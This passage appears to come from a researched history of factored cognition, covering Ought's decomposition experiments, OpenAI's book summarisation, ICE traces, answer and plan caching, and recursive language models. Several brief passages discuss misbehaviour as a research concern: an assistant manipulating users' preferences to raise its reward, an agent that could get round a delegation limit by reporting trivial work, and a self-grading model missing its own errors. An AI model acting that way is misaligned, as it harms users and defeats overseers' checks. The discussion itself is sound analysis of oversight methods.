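Relay had no automation either. Across the two apps, Ought had used about 100 hours of participants' time by the end of 2018. Ought learned a lot about running such experiments, but it trained its 2019 models on other data.

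### GPT-2 and a very small frog

Ought made its first models of human decomposition by fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a general model on examples of one task.

One Ought project used Complex Web Questions, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts. One question asks what role the actress who played Martha Alston has in *Finding Nemo*. A natural first subquestion is who played Martha Alston, and the next is what role that actress has in *Finding Nemo*. Ought's system used GPT-2 to write subquestions, looked up each one on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

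That figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't measure the quality of the subquestions alone. Errors could also come from the search or from combining the results. If all three stages were equally reliable and failed independently, each would succeed about 67% of the time, since 0.67³ ≈ 0.30. Ought also didn't report a score for a system that searches for the whole question at once, which would have shown whether breaking the question down helped.

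The other project was closer to step imitation. Ought began compiling its own dataset of numerical estimates, with questions such as how much all the world's beards weigh. GPT-2 could learn to break these down from human demonstrations only when the data had a very rigid structure. Ought's example is about *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How many cells are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis* frog? |
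| Formalization | number of cells in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis* frog |
| A1 | volume of an adult *Paedophryne amauensis* frog |
| A2 | volume of a cell in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis* frog |
| Aggregation | A1 / A2 |

The model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time on questions held back from training. This probably understates how many of its steps were useful, since dividing the frog's mass by the mass of a cell would work equally well but would not match the example. Even so, a 15% match rate is far too low for a long chain of steps.

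The format also leaves out most of what Ought had wanted in a step log. It has no pointers or notes, and the person chooses the subquestions and how to combine them before seeing any answers. A model trained on such examples can't learn how people change their plan after an unexpected answer.

Ought considered the results of both projects weak initial evidence that fine-tuning general language models to break down questions might be promising. It next wanted to study questions that require world knowledge to break down well, since GPT-2 had already picked up such knowledge from its original training.

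Ought also wanted to estimate how much data it would take to automate its participants' work. Earlier research had found that a model's error on new examples, called the validation loss, often follows a power law. With n training examples,

L(n) = a · n^(−b)

where a and b depend on the task. Halving the loss therefore takes k = 2^(1/b) times as much data. If b is 0.5, k is 4, but if b is 0.25, k is 16, and halving the loss twice takes 256 times as much data.

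Ought found the same kind of relationship when it trained models on Complex Web Questions, numerical estimates and mathematical word problems. It calculated k for several kinds of estimation data, which helped it choose the rigid format above. It did not publish the values of k or estimate how much data full automation would take.

A power law of this kind can't continue indefinitely when people disagree. If half of them would divide volumes and half would divide masses, a model can't predict which the next person will choose, however much data it has.

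### What a demonstration leaves out

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to break down tasks and began asking them to break down the evaluation of answers, a change it described as moving from *factored generation* to *factored evaluation*. For example, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, a participant would now decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer.

Ought had practical reasons for choosing factored evaluation over factored generation. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, people don't need to reproduce them through a tree. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. Generation also required enormous trees for any interesting task. Ought could have let oracles answer most of the subtrees and had adversaries choose which ones to expand, but that would already have been close to factored evaluation.

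The most important reason for step logs is that an imperfect imitator can't tell from a demonstration which departures from it are worse. In the frog example, a model might divide masses instead of volumes, which is fine, or multiply the two volumes, which is useless. A simple text comparison would wrongly rank the multiplication higher, because it differs from the demonstration by only one symbol, while the division of masses differs by several words.

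The usual training objective for imitation has the same gap. If a person takes step s in context c, the logarithmic loss for that example is

−log p(s | c)

where p is the probability the model gives to the step. Suppose two models both give 60% to dividing the volumes. One gives the other 40% to dividing masses, and the other gives it to multiplying volumes. Both have exactly the same loss, because the formula depends only on the probability of the recorded step. More demonstrations would help if other people divided masses in the same context, but a log of open-ended questions will rarely contain the same context twice.

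None of this matters if the model can imitate people perfectly. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* notes that an earlier method by Abbeel and Ng relies on a similar assumption, under which the learner can always find behaviour the evaluator can't distinguish from the expert's. The author was more interested in learners that can't reproduce human behaviour exactly.

A comparison provides the missing information. If a judge prefers dividing the masses to multiplying them, the model learns which of its own possible outputs is better, even though neither matches what a person wrote.

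### Judges who have not read the text

A person may not know which of two answers is better, so Ought had people break down this decision too. Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* uses the example of someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert recommends it, another advises against it, and the person can't tell who is right. But they can ask which factors people discuss in the ten most relevant Reddit posts, and check the answers by reading the posts. With enough small questions of this kind, they can work up to the original one.

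In the experiments, a judge had to answer a question about a text, such as what a music reviewer thought of an album, while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole text, an honest one and one who tried to make a wrong answer sound convincing. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to a new judge, who again had to choose between an honest and a malicious answer. The experts could not lie about quotations from the text.

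By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a combined 150-plus hours a week on these experiments, according to Ought. In less than a week, they put in more hours than Mosaic and Relay together had used in the second half of 2018. But Ought still hadn't shown that the method worked reliably. It had hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing, but many of the strategies they found suited only the rules of this game. The trees were also still too large. One ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never produced an answer to the root question.

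Ought then ran a smaller experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), which used short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant only one step of an argument. People who saw only the main claim could not tell true claims from false ones. Checking the arguments one or two levels down gave better results than chance, because people could identify implausible steps in the arguments for false claims.

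However, participants disagreed a lot about whether a given step was valid, so the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their votes, even for arguments of only one to five steps. This disagreement is direct evidence against treating different people as one H, as replay in Patchwork did.

Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts.

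### Summarising books with a fixed tree

OpenAI was the first to train a model on many human records from a deep tree. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Jeff Wu had earlier helped Ought fine-tune GPT-2, and Paul Christiano was one of the team's two managers.

The tree came from a simple program, so neither people nor the model had to decide how to break down the task:

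1. Split the book into passages of about 600 tokens, or word fragments. An average book has about 200 passages.
2. Summarise each passage, with earlier summaries as background.
3. Join 10 to 13 of these summaries and summarise the result.
4. Repeat until there is one summary of the whole book, usually after three rounds of combining.

A single model summarised the text at every level. Each record pairs the text at a node with either a summary that a person wrote or a person's choice between two of the model's summaries. The records therefore contain no subquestions or other choices about what to do next.

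The researchers first trained the summariser to imitate the written summaries. They then used the other kind of record to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which summary people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the summariser to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept the summariser from drifting too far from what it had learned by imitation.

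Wu and colleagues tested whether comparisons are worth collecting. On passages from the beginning of books, a model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each was clearly better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Comparisons were also over three times as fast to collect, at about 1.8 minutes each.

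These results are consistent with Ought's argument about demonstrations, but they don't rule out other explanations. Comparisons might also help because they are about the model's own outputs, including its mistakes, whereas a demonstration only shows what a person would have written.

Dividing up the book made the data much faster to collect. A person needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and more than an hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as a task at a single node. The project collected about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons. In the same time, people could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books. Dividing up a question in Mosaic had made it slower to answer, because a group of people worked through the whole tree. In the book project, people worked only at selected nodes, and a model wrote the summaries below them.

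For the final test, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best large model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but were significantly better on average.

The whole-book summaries also scored much lower than the summaries at individual nodes. One reason is that errors build up from level to level. People judged each summary only against the text at its node, so a summary that repeated a mistake from the summaries below, such as confusing two characters, could still get a high rating. Wu and colleagues would have preferred people to judge each summary against the book itself, with the lower summaries as an aid. They chose the simpler method partly because their models could read only about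 2,000 tokens at a time.

Training on the higher levels of the tree helped surprisingly little. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and their combined summary did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree. The last full-tree model was worse than the one before it, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. They found that people agreed less about which summary was better when the text at the node was less coherent. Records from the upper levels are therefore less reliable when the model makes many mistakes lower down.

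Some mistakes came from splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The model, which had only that passage, wrote that it was a proposal of marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance. Other information is lost when summaries are themselves summarized, such as a resentment that builds through many small details, none important enough for a chapter summary. A better way of splitting the book might prevent the first kind of mistake, but Wu and colleagues doubted that it would solve the second.

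The tree makes it easier to find where a mistake came from. A reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can often trace it through the intermediate summaries to the passage it was based on. Those summaries remained available because Wu and colleagues never distilled the tree into a model that summarizes a book directly.

The same tree could also answer questions. When the researchers added a question to the instructions at every node, they found the correct answer in the final output for 29 of 100 questions about books and films, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. But the whole tree had to run again for each question.

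The people and the model didn't always work from the same information. To save time, people usually handled the opening passages of a book in one sitting, so they had seen more of the text than the model had when it did the same task. The model could also draw on information that wasn't in its input. When the researchers renamed many characters in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort". Ought had isolated its workers to keep unrecorded knowledge out of their steps, but restricting a language model's input doesn't remove what it learned in earlier training.

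## Language models at the nodes: traces, caches and training on traces (2022–2026)

OpenAI's 2021 book project needed many human demonstrations and comparisons to train its summariser. By 2022, general language models could carry out many small steps from written instructions alone. A developer could write the breakdown of a task as an ordinary program and call a model wherever a step required judgement. The log of such a run is a *trace*. Like a step log, it pairs each worker's input with its output, but the worker may be a model, a person or a mixture.

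### One recipe for people and models

Ought (2022) released the Interactive Composition Explorer, or ICE, on 6 October 2022. ICE is an open-source Python library for writing and inspecting programs of this kind, and Ought used it in its own work on Elicit. In ICE, a *recipe* is a program that breaks a task into subtasks, and an *agent* carries out one subtask, such as completing a text or choosing between options. The same recipe can run with different agents, depending on a setting called the mode:

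| Mode | Who handles each call |
|---|---|
| `machine` | A language model, usually GPT-3 |
| `human` | A person typing at the command line |
| `augmented` | A person, who sees the model's answer as a default and can keep or change it |

According to the documentation for Ought's *Interactive Composition Explorer*, a recipe means that if a person carried out its steps and did a good job in each workspace in isolation, the overall answer would be good. Human work therefore remains the standard for a recipe even when a model carries out every step.

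ICE is designed for agents that keep no state between subtasks, so a model fits it better than a person does. Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022) point out in *Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial for ICE, that a debate recipe could create its two debaters afresh at every turn, since no agent has any hidden state "except for humans". Someone who handles 20 calls in a row in `human` mode remembers the earlier ones, as a lone user of Mosaic did.

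The tutorial includes a recipe for recursive question-answering. Given the question "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?", the recipe does the following:

1. Ask the agent for two to five subquestions, worded so that each makes sense without the original question.
2. Answer all the subquestions in parallel by running the same recipe one level deeper.
3. Show the agent the subquestions and their answers, and ask for an answer to the original question.

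At the deepest level, the agent answers directly. With five subquestions per question, a tree takes 7 calls if it has one level of subquestions and 37 if it has two. When GPT-3 answered directly, it wrote that creatine improves cognition in people with dementia. With one level of subquestions it called the evidence mixed, and with two levels it called the evidence inconclusive. One example isn't enough to tell whether the more cautious answers are also more accurate.

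In this recipe, the agent chooses all the subquestions at once, whereas a person using Patchwork could read one answer before deciding what to ask next. Stuhlmüller and colleagues leave a sequential version as an exercise.

ICE records the inputs and outputs of every asynchronous function, including every call to an agent, along with the source code and any other values the developer marks. It skips ordinary synchronous functions, on the assumption that they are simple and fast. For a call to a model, the trace contains the exact prompt. A model without memory has no other input, so the trace lacks only what the model learned in training. In `augmented` mode, a person who accepts the default without reading it leaves the same answer as one who accepts it after checking carefully, so the answer alone can't show how much thought the person gave it.

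### Reading traces to improve the program

In 2018, Ought wanted records of steps mainly to automate them. Once a model could perform the steps, people could use the records to improve the program. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe doing this at Ought in *Iterated Decomposition*. They wrote the simplest breakdown that might work and ran it on examples with known answers. When an answer was wrong, they read the trace to find the step that had failed. They then rewrote that step, for instance by breaking it down further or giving the model more context, and ran the program again.

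They tried this on three tasks that involve answering questions about research papers. Each task started from the method Elicit was using at the time, in which one model picked the paragraph that looked most relevant and a second model, text-davinci-002, answered from that paragraph. Accuracy improved on every part of every task, measured on examples that the team had held back:

| Task | Question | Test items | Elicit's method | Best breakdown |
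|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebos | Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Placebos | What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Participant flow | Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Participant flow | Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Participant flow | How well did each group follow its treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Qasper | Varied questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

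The traces showed why Elicit's method got the placebo question wrong for 14 trials. All 14 had used a placebo, but the first model had failed to pick the passage that said so most clearly. The team added two new ways to check for a placebo. One copied how the researchers read a paper, by listing the groups in the trial and checking whether any received a placebo. The other asked the same question of every paragraph and combined the answers.

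Accuracy rose to 98%, and the traces showed that almost all of the improvement came from checking every paragraph. The steps that copied human reading returned "unclear" whenever they found a likely placebo group, because they also found that participants might have been able to tell which group they were in. With only the final scores, the team might have credited the wrong part of the program.

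Reppert and colleagues also tried a simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label". It answered the yes-or-no question correctly 94% of the time, so answering it hardly required a language model. But the search described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time, and the team found keywords less useful for questions about following treatment, because papers use many different words for this.

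For that question, 80% of the errors were wrong claims that the paper didn't mention something. The traces showed that all of these errors came from the choice of paragraph. To fix this, the team used the answering model to choose paragraphs as well. The program measured how likely the model was to reply that a paragraph didn't contain the answer, and kept the paragraphs where this reply was unlikely. That raised accuracy from 53% to 61%. Adding a few examples of good answers written by experts raised it to 70%. A handful of these human demonstrations was enough because they went into the prompt instead of a training set.

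The final program for participant flow also worked best on Qasper, which suggests that parts of a good breakdown can carry over to other questions. Small test sets limit the evidence, especially the set of 20 placebo descriptions. The method also depends on having correct answers, which the developers always had. On a question that nobody can answer, a developer can still read the traces but can't use a list of wrong answers to choose which ones to read.

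Reppert and colleagues expected language models to take over this work too, by writing the breakdowns, diagnosing errors and revising the program, eventually while a task is running. They hoped people would still be able to understand in principle how a system had solved a task, even if machines did almost all of the breaking down and supervising.

### Replaying calls to a model

A developer who changes one step of a program and reruns it can avoid repeating the unchanged calls by storing their answers. For example, omarmung's *icejs*, a version of ICE for another programming language, has `machine` and `augmented` modes that save results to disk. The rule is the same as in Patchwork, except that the stored answers may come from a model.

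Some tools replay whole runs. Stagehand, which automates web browsing, records an agent's actions the first time the agent carries out a task. If a later run has the same instruction, starting address, options and configuration, Stagehand repeats the recorded actions without calling a model, which is 10 to 100 times faster according to its documentation. Patchwork compared every screen with its records before repeating a step, whereas Stagehand matches runs only on these starting conditions, so a run can match a recording even if the web pages have changed since it was made.

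Algolia, which sells search software, warns its customers about a similar problem. Its cache matches requests by how their search tools are configured, not by what those tools return, so it may keep giving answers that refer to old results after the search index changes. In both products, the match leaves out something that the original action depended on.

Replay also assumes that a worker always gives the same response to the same input. Language models usually don't, because they choose each word partly at random. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 80% of the time. If ten people ask it separately, about eight of them get the right answer. With a cache, everyone gets the first person's answer, so there is an 80% chance that all ten get the right answer and a 20% chance that none do. The average accuracy is the same, but a wrong first answer is reused for as long as it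 stays in the cache.

The problem is worse if a program asks the same question three times and takes a majority vote. With independent answers, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

An exact cache returns the first answer three times, which brings accuracy back down to 80%. A developer can prevent this by storing the first, second and third attempts separately.

### When similar questions need different answers

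Exact replay fails when someone rewords a question. *Semantic caches* are meant to handle rewording by comparing meanings. A small model turns each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. If a new question's embedding is close enough to a stored one, the cache returns the stored answer.

It is hard to decide when two questions are similar enough to share an answer. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) gives the example of asking for a company's "MAU in Q1 2024" and its "MAU in Q1 2025", where MAU stands for monthly active users. Such pairs often score above 0.95 for similarity, where 1 means identical, but need different answers. The same is true of questions about "revenue growth" and "revenue decline". The paper's system runs several further checks on a question's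 meaning and calls the model if any check fails. In a test, it failed to recognise seven paraphrases, which led to extra work but no wrong answers.

In Patchwork, a year hidden behind a locked pointer couldn't have affected the recorded action. Comparing embeddings only lets us estimate whether a different year would matter.

Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *vCache*, let the operator set a limit on errors, such as 1% of all questions. Their cache learns separately for each stored answer how similar a new question has to be. From this it makes a cautious estimate r of the chance that the stored answer would be wrong. If the limit is δ, the cache reuses the answer with probability

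min(1, δ / r)

and otherwise calls the model. With a limit of 1% and an estimated risk of 5%, it reuses the answer one time in five, so the chance of giving a wrong answer is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. If the estimated risk is 1% or less, it always reuses the answer. The guarantee requires that the learned curve has the right shape and that the mix of questions doesn't change over time.

Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, found that vCache is often too cautious. On three public question sets, it made only 12% to 55% of the errors it was allowed. vCache reuses a stored answer only after comparing it with at least four fresh answers from the model, and in 33% to 64% of cases the closest stored answer had been compared with fewer than four. Their cache, Surplus, shares this evidence among paraphrases of the same question and uses the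 error allowance where reuse seems safest.

They tested the caches on five streams of questions with three error limits each, which makes 15 tests. The table gives the share of questions answered from the cache at a limit of 1%, for three of the streams:

| Cache | Chat prompts | Classification tasks | Web searches | Tests within the limit | Worst error rate, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
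| Fixed threshold of 0.99 | 32.3% | 14.8% | 8.6% | 10 of 15 | 5.2 |
| vCache | 16.4% | 17.4% | 3.5% | 14 of 15 | 1.4 |
| Surplus | 25.5% | 25.5% | 6.9% | 15 of 15 | 0.8 |

Even a threshold of 0.99 was too loose in a third of the tests, but on another stream it was so strict that the cache answered only 0.1% of the questions.

Surplus also rechecks its stored answers, which Patchwork never did with recorded actions. It picks a random share φ of the questions it would have answered from the cache and sends them to the model anyway. If A of the stored answers turn out to be wrong in these audits, the estimated number of wrong answers that users have received is

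A × (1 − φ) / φ

With 5% of questions audited and three errors found, the estimate is 57. Cui and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average whatever order the questions arrive in. When errors exceed the limit, Surplus becomes stricter.

*MVR-cache* (2026) measures similarity better than vCache and so reuses more answers under the same limit, but its training needs answers to 3,000 prompts per dataset. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) has a language model judge whether a stored answer fits a new question. The judge runs in the background to avoid delaying requests, so its approvals apply only to later ones. If 10% of requests use approved answers and the judge wrongly approves 2% of pairs, this adds errors to at most 0.2% of requests.

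All of these limits apply only to disagreement between the cache and the model, not to the model's own mistakes, because the cache checks a stored answer by comparing it with the answer the model would give now. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache modelled on vCache on tasks where the language model was right only 8% to 38% of the time. Between 62% and 92% of the cache's answers were wrong, about the same as without it. A question tree that uses such a cache can therefore save a great deal of work while repeating the model's mistakes.

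### Reusing plans

Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Plan Caching*, store the steps an agent took rather than its final answer. Stored answers are of little use when they depend on outside data, because two requests to summarise a dataset may need the same steps but have completely different results. After a successful run, their system takes the log and removes the lengthy reasoning and details such as names and numbers. It files the resulting plan template under a keyword such as "mean calculation". When a new task has exactly the same keyword, a small, cheap model fills in the template. Otherwise a large model makes a new plan.

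The template resembles the reusable multiplication commands in Patchwork, except that a language model removes the details afterwards and has to identify which ones don't matter, whereas in Patchwork the person had to leave them out from the start.

Across the agent tasks tested, plan caching cut costs by 50.31% and waiting time by 27.28% on average. It kept 96.61% of the accuracy the system achieved when the large model made every plan. On GAIA, a set of varied research tasks, the cost fell from $69.02 to $16.27 and accuracy from 37.58% to 36.97%. GAIA tasks are so specific that they seldom recur, which made matching plans harder to find. Ought had the same difficulty with ordinary questions in 2018.

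The small model answered 85.5% of questions about company finances correctly when it received a template, but 72% when it received the whole log of an earlier run, because the full logs were too long and cluttered for it. *SemanticALLI* (2026) argues for storing intermediate steps as well as final responses, because similarity between requests captures their general idea better than the constraints that make an answer correct.

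Replay is now routine in industry. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends that agent developers reuse answers for equivalent tasks and reuse plans for recurring tasks. It warns that giving all stored answers the same expiry time can lead to outdated responses.

### Models that call themselves

In an ICE recipe, a developer decides how to break a task down. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, leave this to the model. They store the user's input, which may be millions of words long, as a variable in a Python session. The main model, called the root, at first sees only some basic facts about it, such as its length and opening characters. It then writes code to examine the input, and the code can call a language model on any part of it. For example, the root could count how many of 3,000 questions are about places:

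```python
count = 0
for line in context.split("\n"):
    reply = llm_query("Is this about a place? Reply yes or no: " + line)
    if reply == "yes":
        count += 1
print(count)
```

The variable `context` works much like a locked pointer. Printing part of the text unlocks that part, though the system cuts off long output. The main difference from Patchwork is that one action can start thousands of subquestions.

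Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested GPT-5 as the root, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the subquestions. The scores are percentages:

| Setup | Questions about code | Research across 1,000 documents | Counting over a long list | Comparing all pairs in a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Input in a variable, no subquestions | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of subquestions | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
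| Up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, GPT-5 alone couldn't always fit the input in its context window, and almost all of the gain comes from keeping the input out of the prompt. Two existing coding agents did about as well on these tasks when they received the input as a file. Subquestions matter more when the answer depends on nearly every line or pair of lines, because the model can't find what it needs with a simple search.

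Results also depend heavily on the model. The score of Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion parameters, fell from 48% to 26% on the counting task when it could use a second level of subquestions. It often made coding mistakes, and the extra level gave it more chances to make them. It also tended to make thousands of calls for simple tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the main experiments with two other open models and found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, badly formatted answers and very high costs.

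Breaking up a task can greatly reduce accuracy when the parts need to be considered together. *DAR* (2026) tested whether models can apply written rules, such as an airline's policies, to particular cases. GPT-5.1 got 86.3% of the airline cases right when it received them directly, but only 12.5% when it worked as a recursive language model. On a numerical task, its accuracy fell from 69.2% to 11.4%. The two methods differed little on simple yes-or-no questions.

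In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) argue that models shouldn't write their own loops, because a model may write an efficient loop in one run and a poor one in the next. In their system, the model gives an instruction and a list, and ordinary software applies the instruction to every item, checks the format of the results and retries failures. Using the same model, their coding agent did better than Anthropic's Claude Code on the counting task at every length from 32,000 to 1 million tokens.

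The same system has a rule against endless delegation, which Ought wanted to prevent with shrinking budgets. An agent working on a delegated task must state which part of the work it will keep before it can delegate further, and the software refuses if it keeps nothing. Ehrlich and Blackman regard this as a guarantee that delegation will end, and they saw no runaway cases. But unlike a numerical budget, the rule relies on the agent's own description of its work, so an agent could keep something trivial each time and continue delegating.

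### Training a model on another model's steps

Small models are poor at working this way without training, so Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained one on the traces of a larger one. The method is step imitation with a model in the place of H:

1. Qwen3-Coder worked on 750 tasks involving long documents, which produced 2,250 traces.
2. The researchers removed every trace that scored zero or had only one step. This left 1,072.
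3. They split each trace into the root's separate steps. Each training example paired everything the root had seen so far with what it did next.
4. They dropped examples that were too long for the smaller model, and a program corrected common formatting mistakes.
5. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to predict the steps.

The smaller model learned only the root's steps. The researchers reasoned that it could already answer subquestions, which are much like any other questions, and that the hard part is deciding what to ask. Leaving out the other steps also kept the training data manageable, since a single trace can contain very many subquestions.

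The correction in the fourth step made a large difference. Qwen3-Coder often confused the command for giving an answer directly with the one for returning a variable. One form of this mistake affected 16% of its steps, and another affected 13%. Without the correction, the smaller model learned to make the same mistakes.

Training took the equivalent of 48 hours on a single high-end chip. It improved the small model's scores by a median of 28% across the four tasks in the table above, even though the training tasks came from a different collection. The trained model was also more than three times as fast, because it made better decisions and fewer mistakes. The result isn't directly comparable with Ought's 2019 GPT-2 experiments, but step imitation is probably much easier when the learner is already a capable model and the teacher can produce thousands of examples.

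A model can also learn to delegate without examples to copy. In a second experiment, the same researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to find and reproduce passages in long texts. It trained on texts of up to 64,000 tokens with two passages to track, and its performance improved on texts of up to a million tokens with eight passages.

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) extends reinforcement learning to the whole tree. One model works at every node and learns when to delegate, how to describe a subtask and how to combine the results. A program can often check the final result, but subtasks are harder to score because the model makes them up along the way and the program has no correct answers for them.

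In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) address this by training the model to write criteria for each subtask and judge the results against them. On two sets of text-based tasks, this raised scores by an average of 5.38 and 13.14 points over other recursive agents. Ought's factored evaluation used human judges, whereas here a single model sets the subtask, carries it out and grades it, so it may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it.

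### How much of the work people still do

Very few of the steps in recent traces come from people. What people contribute instead is mostly instructions, programs and ways of checking results:

| Records | Who breaks down the task | Who carries out the steps | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwork, 2018 | People | People, with replay | Every action that isn't a replay |
| Book summaries, 2021 | A fixed program | A model, with people at selected nodes | The program and about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons |
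| ICE in `machine` mode, 2022–2023 | Mostly a developer | A model | The program, prompts and correct answers |
| Traces used to train Qwen3-8B | A larger model | Models | Instructions, example programs and rules for filtering |
| Self-evaluating agents, 2026 | The model being trained | The same model | The training method and tasks with checkable results |

Results can still depend heavily on the instructions. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested GPT-5.2 on a set of long reasoning problems, where it solved 38.7% on its own and 50.6% as a recursive language model. Adding the researchers' hints about how to break the problems down raised the score to 65.6%, a larger gain than recursion alone had produced. In mathematics, recursion without hints reduced the score from 26% to 5.6%, and the hints raised it to 32%.

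None of the 1,072 traces used to train Qwen3-8B contains a step by a person. The researchers selected the traces by their final scores and corrected their format. Ought had wanted its records to show reasoning that people approve of, but a trace could pass this filter with steps that no person would have endorsed, as long as the result earned some credit.

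## Whether recorded steps preserve what people intended

Ought's case for recording steps in 2018 depended on people approving of them.

### The argument from endorsed steps

Whether a system is really trying to help depends on how it makes decisions. In the May 2018 talk, Ought therefore proposed supervising the system's reasoning, so that any bad outcome would have to result from steps that people had endorsed and could look up in the log.

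The talk gave another reason to build on human steps. A developer who writes a goal into a system has to take a position on how an ideal agent should make decisions, weigh evidence and learn what people value, though nobody has settled these questions. A system that reasons as careful people do would instead be as uncertain about them as people are.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) also argued, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, that having people rate each action separately reduces an assistant's incentive to manipulate its user. An assistant rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction over months of conversation can get more reward by nudging the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. With separate ratings, a later change in the user's preferences doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't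 reinforce the manipulation. The assistant might still manipulate the user by accident, and the benefit shrinks if raters judge a step by how things turned out.

These arguments assume that people endorsed the steps. But a log entry shows only that one person once took a particular action on seeing a particular screen. It doesn't record why they took it, and they never agreed to every later use of the action.

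### Mistakes and disagreements under replay

One person's mistake can spoil a whole tree, and larger trees give people more chances to make mistakes. Ought pointed out in its taxonomy that splitting up the work leaves each person with less responsibility, but each still has to split it well and make clear how far others can rely on their reply.

With replay, people make fewer mistakes, but the system repeats each one whenever the same context comes up. Suppose a tree contains 50 different contexts, each of which comes up 20 times, and people choose wrongly 1% of the time. If a person handles every step, a run contains 1,000 human actions and about 10 mistakes, and almost no run is flawless. With replay, people act only 50 times, and there is a 61% chance that they make no mistakes, in which case every later run of the same tree is flawless too. In the other 39% of cases, at least one mistake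 occurs 20 times in every run. Running the tree again won't reveal the mistake, because the second run will agree with the first. Somebody has to check the recorded actions before the system reuses them, or keep sending a few old contexts back to people.

Different conventions can cause errors even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose one person answers "Where is `$2` in the list `$1`?" by counting from zero, as programmers do, and replies "2" for the third item. Someone in another workspace receives that reply, counts from one, and picks the second item. Either person would have been consistent working alone, but the log now combines their habits into a policy that neither holds, and replay will keep repeating it.

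People disagree about whether steps are correct even in simple arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues asked pairs of raters to look for mistakes in models' solutions to grade-school word problems. For one model, 7.9% of the solutions with correct answers were judged to contain a wrong step if both raters had to agree, but 31.7% were if one rater's opinion was enough. The team also discarded about a fifth of its step ratings for training, because some raters disagreed with others too often and some problems were ambiguous. Ought's participants had also disagreed about arguments over film reviews, which calculation can't settle.

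### Actions chosen without looking

Replay treats the data behind a locked pointer as irrelevant to a person's action, but the person's expectations about that data may have influenced the action.

Suppose a museum employee sees the task "Post `$1` on the website" and posts the text without unlocking it. Reading it would take 2 minutes. Putting an unsuitable post right would take 1,000 minutes, but only one text in 1,000 is unsuitable, because they all come from colleagues. If p is the chance that a text is unsuitable, L the time lost and c the time needed to read it, then reading is worthwhile when

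p × L > c

Here p × L is 1 minute, so the employee reasonably doesn't read the text. Later the museum starts accepting texts from the public, and one in 20 is unsuitable. This raises p × L to 50 minutes, so the employee would now read each one. But the screen hasn't changed, so the scheduler keeps posting texts unread.

The recorded action was right for the data the employee expected, but the log doesn't contain that expectation. The museum could fix this by showing the source of each text on the screen, which would create new contexts and send them to a person, but designers would have to know in advance which background facts matter. Checking afterwards is also difficult in Patchwork, where the people inside a tree can't tell from its workspaces whether somebody unlocked the data.

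Leaving data locked can also protect people's intentions. Ought suggested that if reading something would make a person malfunction, as a very manipulative text might, several people could examine it in small pieces instead. It also expected short messages to remove some security weaknesses.

### Actions with reasons added afterwards

A model that imitates people's steps has to act on unfamiliar screens, where the right action often depends on why people took the original steps. Someone who clicks "Save as" may want to keep the original file or may use that menu out of habit, and a model could infer either reason from the same click.

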